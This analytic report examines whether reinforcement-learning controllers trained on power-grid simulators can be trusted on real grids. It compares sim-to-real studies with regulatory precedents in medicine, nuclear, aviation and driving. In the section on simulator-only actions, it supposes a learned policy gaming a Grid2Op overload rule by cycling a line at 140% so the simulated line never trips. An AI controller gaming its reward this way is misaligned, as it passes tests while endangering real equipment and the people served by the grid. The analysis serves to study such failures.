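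Engineers could test whether errors concentrate in extreme conditions by comparing a model's scores for mild and severe events. For example, its 95% ranges might contain the result in 190 of 200 mild disturbances but only six of ten severe ones. If the ranges were equally reliable in both, four or more misses would occur in about one in 1,000 sets of ten events. Ten severe events could therefore be enough to show that a model gets much worse under stress.

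UKERC quotes Keith Bell, who has studied the probability of a regional shutdown, as saying that the world has one or two major outages a year on average. At that rate, collecting ten outages to check grid models against would take five to ten years, even if every affected utility had saved its model beforehand. Planned tests and smaller disturbances would give earlier results, but mostly about milder conditions.

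Parts of this test already exist. WECC's comparison for July 2012 used the pre-event model and showed the mismatch before engineers recalibrated anything. ENTSO-E's proposed procedure for saving a common model would help, although a copy made before the event would be harder to adjust than one made afterwards.

If all ten predicted ranges for severe events contained the actual outcome, that would be useful evidence against a sharp loss of simulator accuracy under stress. But the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, which is far too high to support a claim of one severe error in 100,000 demands.

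## Whether learned controllers carry over from simulator to equipment

Engineers have tuned relays, governors and voltage controls on imperfect grid models for decades. Some of these controls failed on the real grid, as the Pacific HVDC control did, but utilities rely on many others. Supporters of simulation expect learned controllers to carry over just as well. Whether they do depends on the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in the simulator and on the real system. The same model error can cause a small gap for one controller and a large one for another, and there are two reasons to expect larger gaps when the controller is learned.

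### Actions that work only in the simulator

Training can reward actions that look good only because the simulator is wrong. Grid2Op, the simulator Malik used to test a safety shield, has a rule that a policy could exploit in this way. Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, explain that Grid2Op trips a line immediately if its current exceeds 150% of the line's rating. The controller has ten minutes, or two time steps, to relieve a smaller overload.

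Suppose a policy is rewarded only for keeping the grid running. It could learn to load a line to 140% for two steps, relieve it for one, and repeat. The simulated line would never trip, but a real line would still be hot after five minutes of relief and might eventually sag into a tree. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's treatment of overloads doesn't fully match what operators do.

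Exploiting errors in the 1996 model of the western North American grid would have been more dangerous. A controller trained on it could have learned to shed too little load and rely on steam turbines to cover the remaining shortfall, but the real turbines responded more slowly than the modeled ones.

An engineer tuning a relay on the same model could make the same mistake. But training compares far more alternatives, which makes it more likely to find the simulator's errors. A policy's simulated score can be written as

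simulated score = real score + simulator error

Suppose all the candidate policies perform equally well in reality, and the simulator's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The policy with the best simulated score is the one with the largest error in its favor. With ten candidates, that error averages about 1.5σ. With 1,000 it averages 3.2σ, and with a million, 4.9σ. The same simulator would therefore overestimate the top scorer among a million policies by about three times as much as the top scorer among ten relay settings.

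Similar policies share most of their errors, so a million training steps amount to comparing far fewer than a million independent candidates. The bias is still in the same direction as it would be with independent candidates, and testing the selected policy on new scenarios in the same simulator doesn't remove it.

In a mild example from the work with ISO New England, Shi and colleagues trained a controller to adjust 17 tap-changing transformers on a 200-bus test grid. Without a reward for leaving equipment unchanged, the controller moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. Moving a real tap changer wears it out, but the simulation did not include this wear. Shi and colleagues knew about the omission, so they could correct for it by adding such a reward, and the controller then made fewer adjustments.

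### Inputs unlike the training data

A neural network can also respond erratically to inputs that its training didn't cover. Many networks, including the frequency controllers of Cui and colleagues, have a piecewise linear response, and training sets the slopes only where there is data. Beyond the data, the response continues along whatever slope it has at the edge.

Suppose a network has learned to order 10 more megavolt-amperes of reactive power for every voltage drop of 0.05 per unit at one bus. The sensor there fails and reports zero instead of 0.95. If the network's response stays linear, it orders an extra 190 megavolt-amperes for a bus whose voltage is normal. The equipment's rating would limit the output, but the controller would still push the voltage up as far as the equipment allowed.

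A hand-designed proportional controller without limits would do the same, but an engineer could foresee the problem and add a rule to ignore a reading of zero. Nobody could write such rules for every unusual combination of the 726 voltages that HADREC's Texas controller received.

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) show how badly a policy can perform when its inputs change. They trained an agent to play video games in simulation, then had it play on a separate computer, watching through a camera and pressing keys through an emulated keyboard. Its performance fell far below human level. An agent trained on the physical equipment reached about 49% of human level, so the equipment alone does not explain the drop.

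The comparison with grids is loose because a camera alters every part of the image at once, while a real voltage reading usually looks much like a simulated one. Zhou and colleagues also describe a danger specific to grids, which is that an agent that doesn't account for how long real breakers take to operate could switch several too quickly and cause a short circuit.

### Training on many models

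Supporters of learned control reply that engineers can train a policy on many versions of the grid model, a method called domain randomisation. A policy that exploits an error in one version will do badly in the others, so training will tend to eliminate it.

The single inverter used earlier to illustrate stability proofs shows how this works. At each step, the inverter multiplies the voltage error by 1 − gX, where X is the grid's true sensitivity to reactive power divided by the engineers' estimate, and g is the gain multiplied by that estimate. Training on one model, in which X = 1, would give g = 1. With that setting, the error stops shrinking once the true sensitivity reaches twice the estimate.

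Now suppose training uses models with X spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, and minimises the average squared error after one step. The best gain is

g = (average of X) / (average of X²) = 1.25 / 1.75 ≈ 0.71

This controller remains stable until the true sensitivity is 2.8 times the estimate. In exchange, it removes only 71% of the error per step when the estimate is exact.

An engineer could choose the same gain by hand, but training can make this adjustment for hundreds of interacting devices at once, which would be impractical manually. A learned policy could therefore tolerate more model error than a hand-tuned one, as supporters argue.

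But the extra tolerance has limits. If the true sensitivity were three times the estimate, outside the range used in training, the factor would be −1.14 and the error would grow. Training for the average score can also produce a controller that fails badly in rare cases. If a collapse loses 100 points and happens in one model in 1,000, it lowers the average by only 0.1, so a controller that collapses there but gains 0.2 points in every other model still scores higher. Engineers can train for the worst case instead, but only the worst case among the models they wrote.

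### The ISO New England study

Shi and colleagues tested tolerance to model error by training controllers on grid models with incorrect line impedances. Impedance is a line's opposition to alternating current, and it affects how strongly a change in reactive power moves the voltage. They compared four versions of the training model:

- accurate impedances
- an 8% error on one line
- a 20% error on one line
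- random errors of up to 20% in either direction on every line

They then tested every controller on the accurate model. They used 10,000 episodes for training and 5,000 for testing, and varied the random seeds across five rounds of validation. The tests ran on the 14-bus and 200-bus test grids, not on ISO New England's model.

On the 200-bus grid, the controllers trained on inaccurate models did nearly as well as possible, typically correcting the voltages in a single round of control. The model errors had more effect when the controllers also had to reduce power losses, but Shi and colleagues judged that effect minor. They concluded that the results prove the controllers' "suitability for real-world power grid management".

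The test was easier than it sounds, because an error on one of the grid's 179 lines matters mostly near that line, and random errors on every line partly cancel. If the errors are spread evenly between −20% and +20%, each has a standard deviation of about 11.5%. For ten similar lines in series, the error in the total impedance has a standard deviation of only 3.7%. If a data mistake made every line's impedance 20% too low, the total would also be 20% too low, but Shi and colleagues did not test that kind of error.

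A larger problem with the conclusion is that the study used another steady-state model to represent the real grid. That model used the same power-flow equations as the training model, with more accurate parameters. It could not simulate stalled motors, growing oscillations or relays that trip during a voltage swing. None of the changes that Kosterev and colleagues made to match the 1996 blackout involved line impedances. The study is good evidence that this kind of controller tolerates moderate impedance errors in routine voltage control, but it did not test the controller against the kinds of model errors that mattered in 1996.

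The study's other tests measured whether a controller could handle line outages. Shi and colleagues first disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines on the 200-bus grid at random. They then used ISO New England's model to train a controller on 20 selected contingencies, including some N-2 cases. In some of those scenarios, the outage itself removed the voltage violation, so the controller had nothing to correct. The perfect score in 5,000 scenarios, mentioned earlier, came from a final test of this controller on ten new contingencies.

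This is a success at generalising, since the controller had never trained on those outages. But the 5,000 scenarios shared ten contingencies. If success depends mainly on which lines are out, the test amounts to ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate on a new contingency is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. Shi and colleagues chose the ten for variety and difficulty, which makes the result more impressive than success on ten random outages would be, but makes it harder to estimate a failure rate.

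They also simplified the operator's model, which has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers, by merging buses connected only by breakers. The reduced model therefore had no individual breakers to fail or open and could not reproduce an event like the European busbar coupler splitting a substation in two. Because the impedance errors were introduced only in the smaller grids, no controller was tested on the New England grid with a wrong model and an unfamiliar outage at the same time.

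### A laboratory trial with power hardware

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested a learned volt-var controller partly on physical equipment, as described in *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022). The controller adjusts reactive power to hold a voltage steady. A real-time computer simulated a low-voltage grid with ten connection points, and two 30-kilovolt-ampere amplifiers reproduced one of those points in hardware. The first amplifier supplied the simulated grid voltage. The second acted as a customer's converter, and the controller set its reactive power once a second.

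Before training, the researchers compared this set-up with a software-only version of the same grid. They varied the active power at the connection point from −16 to 16 kilowatts and found the reactive power that kept the voltage at its nominal value.

| Quantity | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive power needed for nominal voltage | −3 to 4.6 kilovars | −4.5 to 6.5 kilovars |
| Delay before the voltage responded, in one example | 5 steps | 7 steps |
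| Voltage after a rise to 3 kilowatts, without control | About 1.004 per unit | Above 1.006 per unit |

The hardware needed roughly 50% more reactive power, which the researchers attribute to capacitors in the amplifier. The difference came partly from the laboratory equipment, so a commercial inverter in the field might differ from its model by more or less. The longer delay also matters for control, because two extra half-second data exchanges add about one second, which is as long as the controller waits between decisions. In the single-inverter example, a delay of one control step halved the highest stable gain.

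The researchers then trained one controller in software and another on the hardware, each for just under three hours, to keep the voltage within 0.005 per unit of nominal. In a 4,000-step test, the software controller kept the voltage within that band throughout. The hardware controller kept it close to the band on average, but the voltage sometimes crossed the limits, especially when active power was low. Both controllers were still improving when training ended, so longer training might have helped.

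This shows that a learned controller can regulate voltage through real power electronics, but not that a controller can carry over from a simulator, because the hardware controller learned on the hardware. The researchers do not report running the software-trained controller on the amplifiers. If it had commanded the amount of reactive power that was correct in software, it would have supplied about two-thirds of what the hardware needed.

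The trial was also small, and its conditions were mild. Load changes could not push the test grid's voltage outside the 10% range allowed on real grids, so the researchers chose a band one-twentieth as wide. There were no faults or severe voltage drops, and only one learned controller acted at a time.

### Moving from one simulator to another

A cheaper way to estimate the gap is to train a controller in a simple simulator and test it in a more detailed one. He, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* for a virtual power plant, a group of small resources that an operator runs as one. The plant combined solar panels, a battery, electric-vehicle charging, and heating and cooling. They trained the controller on a model that treated the whole site as a single bus, then tested it on one that spread the site over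 a distribution network with power losses, voltage limits and line ratings.

One of the controllers they compared was an end-to-end policy, which learned to set the power of every resource directly. Its operating cost rose by 11.94% in the detailed simulator, while the cost of a conventional optimiser, which calculates a new schedule from current measurements and forecasts, rose by 6.94%. Some increase was unavoidable because the simple model left out losses and network limits. The optimiser's increase is a rough measure of this unavoidable part, so about five percentage points of the learned policy's increase need another explanation.

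The end-to-end policy cost about 6% more than the optimiser in the simple model and 10.7% more in the detailed one. Within the detailed model, the gap was 7% in scenarios with familiar patterns and 14% when He and colleagues increased the forecast errors and other uncertainties.

He and colleagues also tested traffic control on an urban expressway. In the simulator used for training, the end-to-end policy let through about 7% more vehicles than conventional feedback control. In a more detailed simulator, that advantage shrank to 0.55%. The policy may have learned to exploit features of the simpler simulator, although unfamiliar inputs could also explain the drop.

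These results do not show that learning always widens the gap. He and colleagues' design uses a language model to choose a general mode for each resource every half hour, while a conventional optimiser sets the power. Its cost rose by 5.62%, a smaller rise than for the optimiser alone. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for the same limited role had a gap of 9.23%, but was 1.9% cheaper than the optimiser in the detailed simulator. Leaving the detailed actions to conventional software seems to help, though He and colleagues were testing their own method.

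Operating cost is also a poor measure of safety. The end-to-end policy issued commands that would have broken a voltage or line limit in an average of 26.8 of the 144 steps in each 12-hour episode, compared with 9.4 for the optimiser. The test software reduced those commands before they took effect, so the simulated network never exceeded its limits. On a real network without that protection, some of the extra cost would have appeared as limit violations instead.

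### Fixes tested on traffic signals

These differences would matter less if training on varied models reliably closed the gap. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of that idea in traffic signal control. It compared 18 fixes under 33 kinds and degrees of mismatch, on ten road networks modelled on real places, using a second simulated environment in place of the real roads.

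They grouped the mismatches into four types, each with a counterpart on a grid:

| Mismatch | Traffic example | Grid counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Failed vehicle detectors | Missing voltage readings |
| Action | Signals that change late | Slow breakers or communication links |
| Dynamics | Drivers slowing down in snow | Motors or generators that respond differently |
| Objective | Emissions left out of the reward | Equipment wear left out of the reward |

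Every type of mismatch made the controllers perform worse. Delayed signals reduced performance the most but were among the easiest problems to fix. The successful controllers predicted the traffic at the time the delayed action would take effect. They recovered most of the lost performance, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the real delay was up to 60. A controller trained with the delay but without this prediction recovered much less.

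For the other three types, a fix that helped on one network could do harm on another. With failed detectors, even the best fix left some controllers performing worse than they did with no fix. Domain randomisation handled changed driving behaviour about as well as methods that estimated the change, but with faulty sensors, a method that reconstructed the true reading had the best median result. When the real signals did not allow some changes that the simulator had allowed, domain randomisation worked best when combined with a shield that blocked forbidden actions.

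The heatmaps behind some of these comparisons show one training run per case, so part of the variation may be chance. Al Rafi and colleagues did repeat the experiments with a second type of controller, and the remaining travel-time gaps agreed within a factor of two in 76% of cases. Traffic also differs from the electric grid, where a late control action can cause cascading outages. But the results weaken any general claim that training on varied models closes the gap. A utility would need to show that its chosen fix works on its own grid, and it has few measurements from severe disturbances to test against.

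### Controllers that struggle without a gap

Some learned controllers fail even in the simulator they were trained in. Marchesini and colleagues trained standard algorithms to keep a simulated grid running for a month in RL2Grid, their benchmark built on Grid2Op. They scored each algorithm by its survival rate, the average share of the month that the grid stayed running.

On the 14-bus grid, the best algorithm scored 0.74 on its own and 0.99 with an added rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of capacity. On the 36-bus and 118-bus grids, no combination scored above 0.29, or about nine days of a thirty-day month. No controller that adjusted generation instead of switching scored above 0.25 on any grid.

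Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and used general-purpose algorithms, so longer training or more specialized algorithms could raise these scores. The scores still show that success on a 14-bus grid is weak evidence of success on larger ones. Much of the improvement on the small grid also came from a hand-written rule. Another algorithm's score rose from 0.07 to 0.86 when the same rule stopped it from acting unnecessarily.

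Subramanian and colleagues, who included researchers from the Dutch and French transmission operators, had reported a much higher figure. Their controller ran a 14-bus grid successfully for a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios, after training on just one. But doing nothing was enough in 297 of them. The controller also chose its actions partly at random and had between 14 and 40 attempts at each scenario, which counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. A controller that succeeded on one attempt in five would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

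That way of scoring makes sense for advisory mode, where an operator can check several suggestions and pick one. With closed-loop authority, the first attempt reaches the grid. Subramanian and colleagues drew the same distinction, and considered autonomous control infeasible for the foreseeable future because it would require too much accuracy and dependability. They also found that training on a different scenario could drastically lower the success rate.

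### What stood in for reality

The studies differ most in what they used in place of a real grid.

| Study | Stand-in for reality | Severe cases | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, impedance tests | Same steady-state model with accurate impedances | None reported as severe | Voltage correction, control effort and losses |
| Shi and colleagues, New England tests | Same model with other outages | 20 contingencies in training, 10 new ones in testing | Rounds needed to correct voltages |
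| *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* | Two amplifiers connected to a simulated grid | None | Voltage deviation and reactive power |
| He and colleagues, virtual power plant | More detailed steady-state simulator | No grid faults; 100 scenarios with greater uncertainty | Operating cost and orders that would break limits |
| Al Rafi and colleagues | Second traffic simulation | No grid cases | Travel time and other traffic goals |
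| Marchesini and colleagues | None; same simulator throughout | Random line outages in some tasks | Share of a month survived |
| Subramanian and colleagues | None; same simulator throughout | No N-1 tests | Weeks with at least one successful attempt |

None of the grid studies here took a policy trained in a simulator, froze it and ran it on power hardware. The laboratory trial had the necessary equipment but trained its hardware controller on that equipment. None of the studies tested transfer under blackout conditions, with motors stalling, protection operating and voltage changing from moment to moment. The New England study included severe outages, but only as steady states.

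They also did not measure how often a controller makes a severe error on equipment, which is necessary to support a claim about rare failures. This rate cannot be calculated from a 12% rise in cost, because a policy could produce that rise by being slightly worse every day, or by working perfectly on most days and failing badly on a few. The reports from Jiangsu and Xinchang, which describe software connected to real grids, give no error rate either.

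## What regulators and other high-stakes fields have accepted as proof

Engineers in other fields already let automatic controllers act on patients, reactors and fusion plasmas, and in some of these cases simulation was a large part of the evidence. How well each case serves as a precedent for learned grid controllers depends on what simulation replaced, what real-world test still followed, and what limited the harm if the controller was wrong.

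### Insulin pumps and the diabetes simulator

An automated insulin system measures a person's glucose every few minutes, calculates a dose and signals a pump to deliver it. Too much insulin can kill, so the system has closed-loop authority over a dangerous action.

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator built at the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin controllers. *Diabetes Technology* describes the simulator's 300 virtual patients (100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults), whose weight, insulin needs and other characteristics vary roughly as much as those of real patients. The simulator runs a day of treatment in under two seconds. Human trials began three months later in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova, using a controller that researchers had designed entirely in simulation.

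The simulator therefore replaced animal testing but not human trials. *Diabetes Technology* calls simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* explains that neither simulators nor animal models fully reproduce the variability of human patients.

According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the accepted simulator left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added these changes. A trial in real patients can expose such an omission within days, because the missing mechanism affects patients at every meal, but omitting a relay from a grid model may make no difference until the grid is close to collapse.

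*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes how researchers widened the human trials in stages, from hospitals to bedside systems at a children's diabetes camp and in homes, and then to portable systems that ran on a phone. The controllers' authority also grew in stages. An early function only stopped the pump when glucose fell too low. The first commercial system that adjusted doses continuously, approved after a larger trial, controlled background insulin but did not automate mealtime doses. This is a good precedent for limiting a controller's authority to what the evidence supports.

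None of these trials was large enough to find rare failures. The largest randomised crossover trial of a fully automated system that *Diabetes Technology* describes had 38 patients. Even if none of them had suffered a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.6% of patients (95% upper confidence limit).

The FDA deals with this partly by collecting data after approval. Its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the conditions that such controllers must meet, and simulation is not among them. Manufacturers need clinical data from representative patients in realistic use. They must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and the controller must log its commands. Where the FDA considers it necessary, manufacturers must also monitor patients for rare adverse events once the product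 is in use.

Monitoring works well here because there are many patients. If 10,000 people use a controller for a year without a severe failure, those 3.65 million patient-days put the failure rate below about one per 1.2 million patient-days. This assumes that failures are independent, which they would not be if a faulty software update reached every pump at once. A utility has only one grid, and most days bring no severe disturbance.

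This case still offers some support for simulation, because the field relies on it for evidence about rare events. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that simulations test events too rare or too harmful to stage in people, such as large sensor errors and communication failures. But if the simulation is wrong, the failure usually harms one patient, and there is often a fallback. For example, one phone-based system returned to the patient's normal pump routine when it lost the sensor signal.

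Developers have also tried neural networks as insulin controllers. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a pilot trial in which six adults each used one, called AIDANET, for a week. The researchers tested it on people even though it closely reproduced the doses of an earlier algorithm. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the earlier algorithm's, with no differences when glucose was below 70 milligrams per decilitre. Most of the learned grid controllers described so far have no earlier algorithm to match, because they were trained to find better actions than existing controls take.

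The FDA has since published general advice on when to trust a simulation, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which recommends judging credibility according to risk. It covers models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles, but not standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes. By analogy, it would cover a conventional grid simulator but not a neural network trained to imitate one.

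### Fusion reactors and particle accelerators

Fusion researchers have trained a control policy in simulation and then run it on real hardware, a step the grid studies left out. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a hot plasma away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator to control all 19 coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. They then ran it on TCV without further tuning, and it set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second.

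In the basic test, the network changed the plasma's current, shape and position over about 0.9 seconds. The researchers aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's boundary within 2 centimetres, and the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In another test, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

Degrave and colleagues credit several features of the training for this success. They added delays, measurement noise and voltage offsets to the simulator, and varied the plasma's pressure and resistivity over ranges taken from experiments. They also trained the network to avoid conditions in which they knew the simulator was inaccurate, by stopping training runs when the plasma entered those conditions and using the reward to discourage the network from entering them.

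A routine voltage controller could learn to keep the grid in conditions where engineers have validated the model, which is what made the tokamak simulator trustworthy. An emergency controller cannot, because the fault pushes the grid into poorly modelled conditions before the controller acts. Grid operators therefore cannot rely on the simulator in the same way during emergencies, when they would most need to.

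The network was still tested on the real machine, TCV, so simulation did not replace the trial. A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it for the first 87 milliseconds before handing over to the network. If the network then lost control, the likely result on a research machine of this size was one failed experiment, although suddenly losing a plasma can damage a larger tokamak. The successful runs show that a learned controller can carry over from simulation to a real machine, but there were far too few of them to bound the rate of rare failures.

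Several other groups have since tested learned controllers on tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of magnetic control on DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U as well as TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports varying the starting temperatures and coil currents in training. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a simulator reconstructed from recorded discharges and used to compare the learned controller with two conventional ones. The learned controller then took over on the real machine in a series of discharges. Grid engineers could copy this procedure for ordinary disturbances, but they have few recordings of severe ones.

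The controller that Adishchev and colleagues trained themselves has run only in simulation, where they use it to plan discharges. It kept the plasma in the intended configuration to the end in 58% of 1,024 test scenarios. For the highest target currents, it did so in 28%, though the researchers believe some of those targets are not achievable. Even in simulation, a conventional controller keeps the plasma vertically stable.

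Particle accelerators are a similar case. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, calls accelerator control the most mature use of reinforcement learning in that field, with policies running on real accelerators. Operators can measure the result directly, for instance by checking how much of the beam gets through, and then try again. If the beam is badly steered, separate protection equipment stops it before it does serious damage, so operators usually lose only some operating time. Anzalone still lists safety and the transfer from simulation to the machine among the open problems.

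### Reactor protection and aircraft software

Nuclear reactor protection software is closer to an emergency grid controller, because both must respond correctly to rare, dangerous events. Engineers can't stage a reactor accident to test the software, so they test it statistically on simulated events. Of all the precedents, this one comes closest to replacing real events with simulated ones.

This is reasonable for reactor protection because the software only has to decide from its measurements whether to shut the reactor down, and shutting down is safe. The test also doesn't need to simulate how the plant would respond to a long series of the software's actions, because the shutdown largely completes the task. A grid controller's first action changes the voltages it measures next, so the test equipment has to simulate the grid's response correctly as well as the original fault.

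Statistical testing also supports only part of the safety claim. The usual example is Sizewell B, the British plant with two protection systems. Littlewood and Strigini put the required failure probability of its protection system at 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that of a proposed later British reactor at 10⁻⁹. Rushby considers about 10⁻⁴ the lowest level that is feasible to test. By the rule of three, demonstrating 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million demands without a failure, a thousand times as many as demonstrating 10⁻⁴.

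If testing established a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for one protection system, the second would still have to act correctly on at least 999 of every 1,000 demands that the first missed. Engineers cannot infer this from the second system's overall failure rate, since the two may fail on the same demands. The nuclear precedent therefore supports combining testing with an independent backup and a safe fallback state.

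Aviation regulators go further and accept failure rates that nobody has measured. Rushby explains their limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, it can be lost in 100 ways. Keeping expected losses to about one over the fleet's life then requires each failure to have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ an hour.

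By a similar calculation, a grid controller that meets 1,000 demands a year for 30 years and could fail severely in ten ways can have each type of failure no more than about once in 300,000 demands. Rushby thinks testing cannot establish a rate that low.

Under DO-178B, aircraft developers meet a list of objectives for designing and checking their software, and they do not test it to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ either. There are 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". Rushby asks why meeting the eight extra objectives for "hazardous" software should reduce the probability of failure from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, as the classification implies. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepting an inadequate method.

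Aviation regulators don't always insist on measured failure rates. They can instead accept software because engineers have written down what it should do and checked that the code does it. Engineers can't do this in the same way for a policy trained on a reward, so the aviation precedent gives learned controllers only limited support.

### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths at all, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

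3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation.

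The argument for simulating driving is the same as the one for simulating grid emergencies, but cars in service accumulate real-world evidence quickly, while a grid-wide controller has no comparable fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive 30,000 miles a year, together they cover 275 million miles in eleven months. Minor crashes are also far more common than deaths, so developers learn about failures before the worst ones occur.

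The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. An assessor considers what the simulation can represent, how closely it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the intended use. Approval also involves physical tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The manufacturer must also report on vehicles in service.

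Utilities could adopt most of these criteria. The hardest to meet would be the requirement that simulations agree with measurements in the conditions that matter. A utility cannot stage a voltage collapse to check its simulation, whereas a car maker can repeatedly stage emergency braking on a test track and compare the results.

### How power-system rules treat automatic control

The closest precedent in the power industry is the remedial action scheme, an automatic system that detects predetermined grid conditions and responds, for example by tripping generators or disconnecting load. Bonneville's WACS was a control of this general type. In North America, NERC's reliability standard PRC-012-2 sets out how such schemes are reviewed before they may act.

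The owner first sends a description of the scheme to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The description includes a summary of technical studies, mostly simulations, showing that the scheme works in the conditions it is meant for. The coordinator normally has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve any reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service.

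Checks continue once the scheme is operating. Planners re-evaluate it at least every five years, partly to see whether it interacts badly with other controls. The owner must help analyse each operation and each failure to operate, correct any deficiency found, and test the scheme's function at least every six years, or every twelve if the scheme has "limited impact". A scheme qualifies as limited impact only if it cannot cause or contribute to events such as cascading or voltage collapse, whether by acting by mistake or by failing to act.

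Conventional schemes set a precedent for relying on simulation. Before one first acts, simulation usually provides most of the evidence that its actions will save the grid, and some of these schemes can trip large power stations. Supporters of learned controllers can fairly ask why a learned controller should need more than that.

A conventional scheme, like a relay, is much easier to check than a learned controller. It might trip two named generators if two named lines are out and flow exceeds a stated limit, so reviewers can simulate each case in which it acts. The standard also requires a new review when the owner changes a scheme's logic for any reason other than correcting an error, and retraining a neural network would probably count as such a change.

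The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. An emergency controller would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a voltage controller would if its main purpose is to reduce losses.

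The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life and to test it before sale against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The supplier must also keep technical documentation, make the system log events, and design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so it allows closed-loop authority. NERC's white paper, by contrast, would leave the final input to the operator. After sale, the supplier must monitor the system and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

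The Act sets no acceptable failure rate. Tests in real-world conditions are optional, and for electricity the supplier assesses its own compliance. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk duties for electricity supply until 2 December 2027.

Neither PRC-012-2 nor the AI Act names simulation as sufficient evidence or prohibits relying on it heavily. Under PRC-012-2, a reviewer who knows the grid judges whether the evidence is sufficient. The AI Act leaves that judgement largely to the supplier, who has to choose the thresholds and defend them if something goes wrong.

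### How two grid controllers compare

The table compares these cases with typical designs for two kinds of learned grid controller. One kind adjusts a few inverters or capacitors on a local network. The other can trip generators and disconnect customers across a whole grid.

| Controller | Knowledge of the physics | Small real trials | Worst loss | Fallback | Stability of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
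| Automated insulin delivery | Partial, since patients vary | Yes, starting with a few patients in hospital | A patient's death | Normal pump routine | Varies by day and by patient |
| TCV tokamak | Good, with known weak areas | Yes, in runs of about a second | Usually one experiment | End the run | Researchers choose them |
| Particle accelerator | Good | Yes, in tuning sessions | Usually lost operating time | Stop the beam | Drifts, but operators can retune |
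| Reactor protection | Good for foreseen faults | Only with artificial demands | A reactor accident | Second protection system | Plant changes little |
| Self-driving car | Good for the car, poor for other road users | Yes, in limited areas | Several deaths | Stop the car | Varies with place and weather |
| Local voltage controller | Good for lines, weaker for inverters and loads | Yes, on one circuit | Local outage or damaged equipment | Fixed settings or a simple controller | Changes as customers add equipment |
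| Grid-wide emergency controller | Poor for relays, loads and inverters under stress | Not at full effect | Regional blackout | Existing relays, possibly too late | Each severe event is different |

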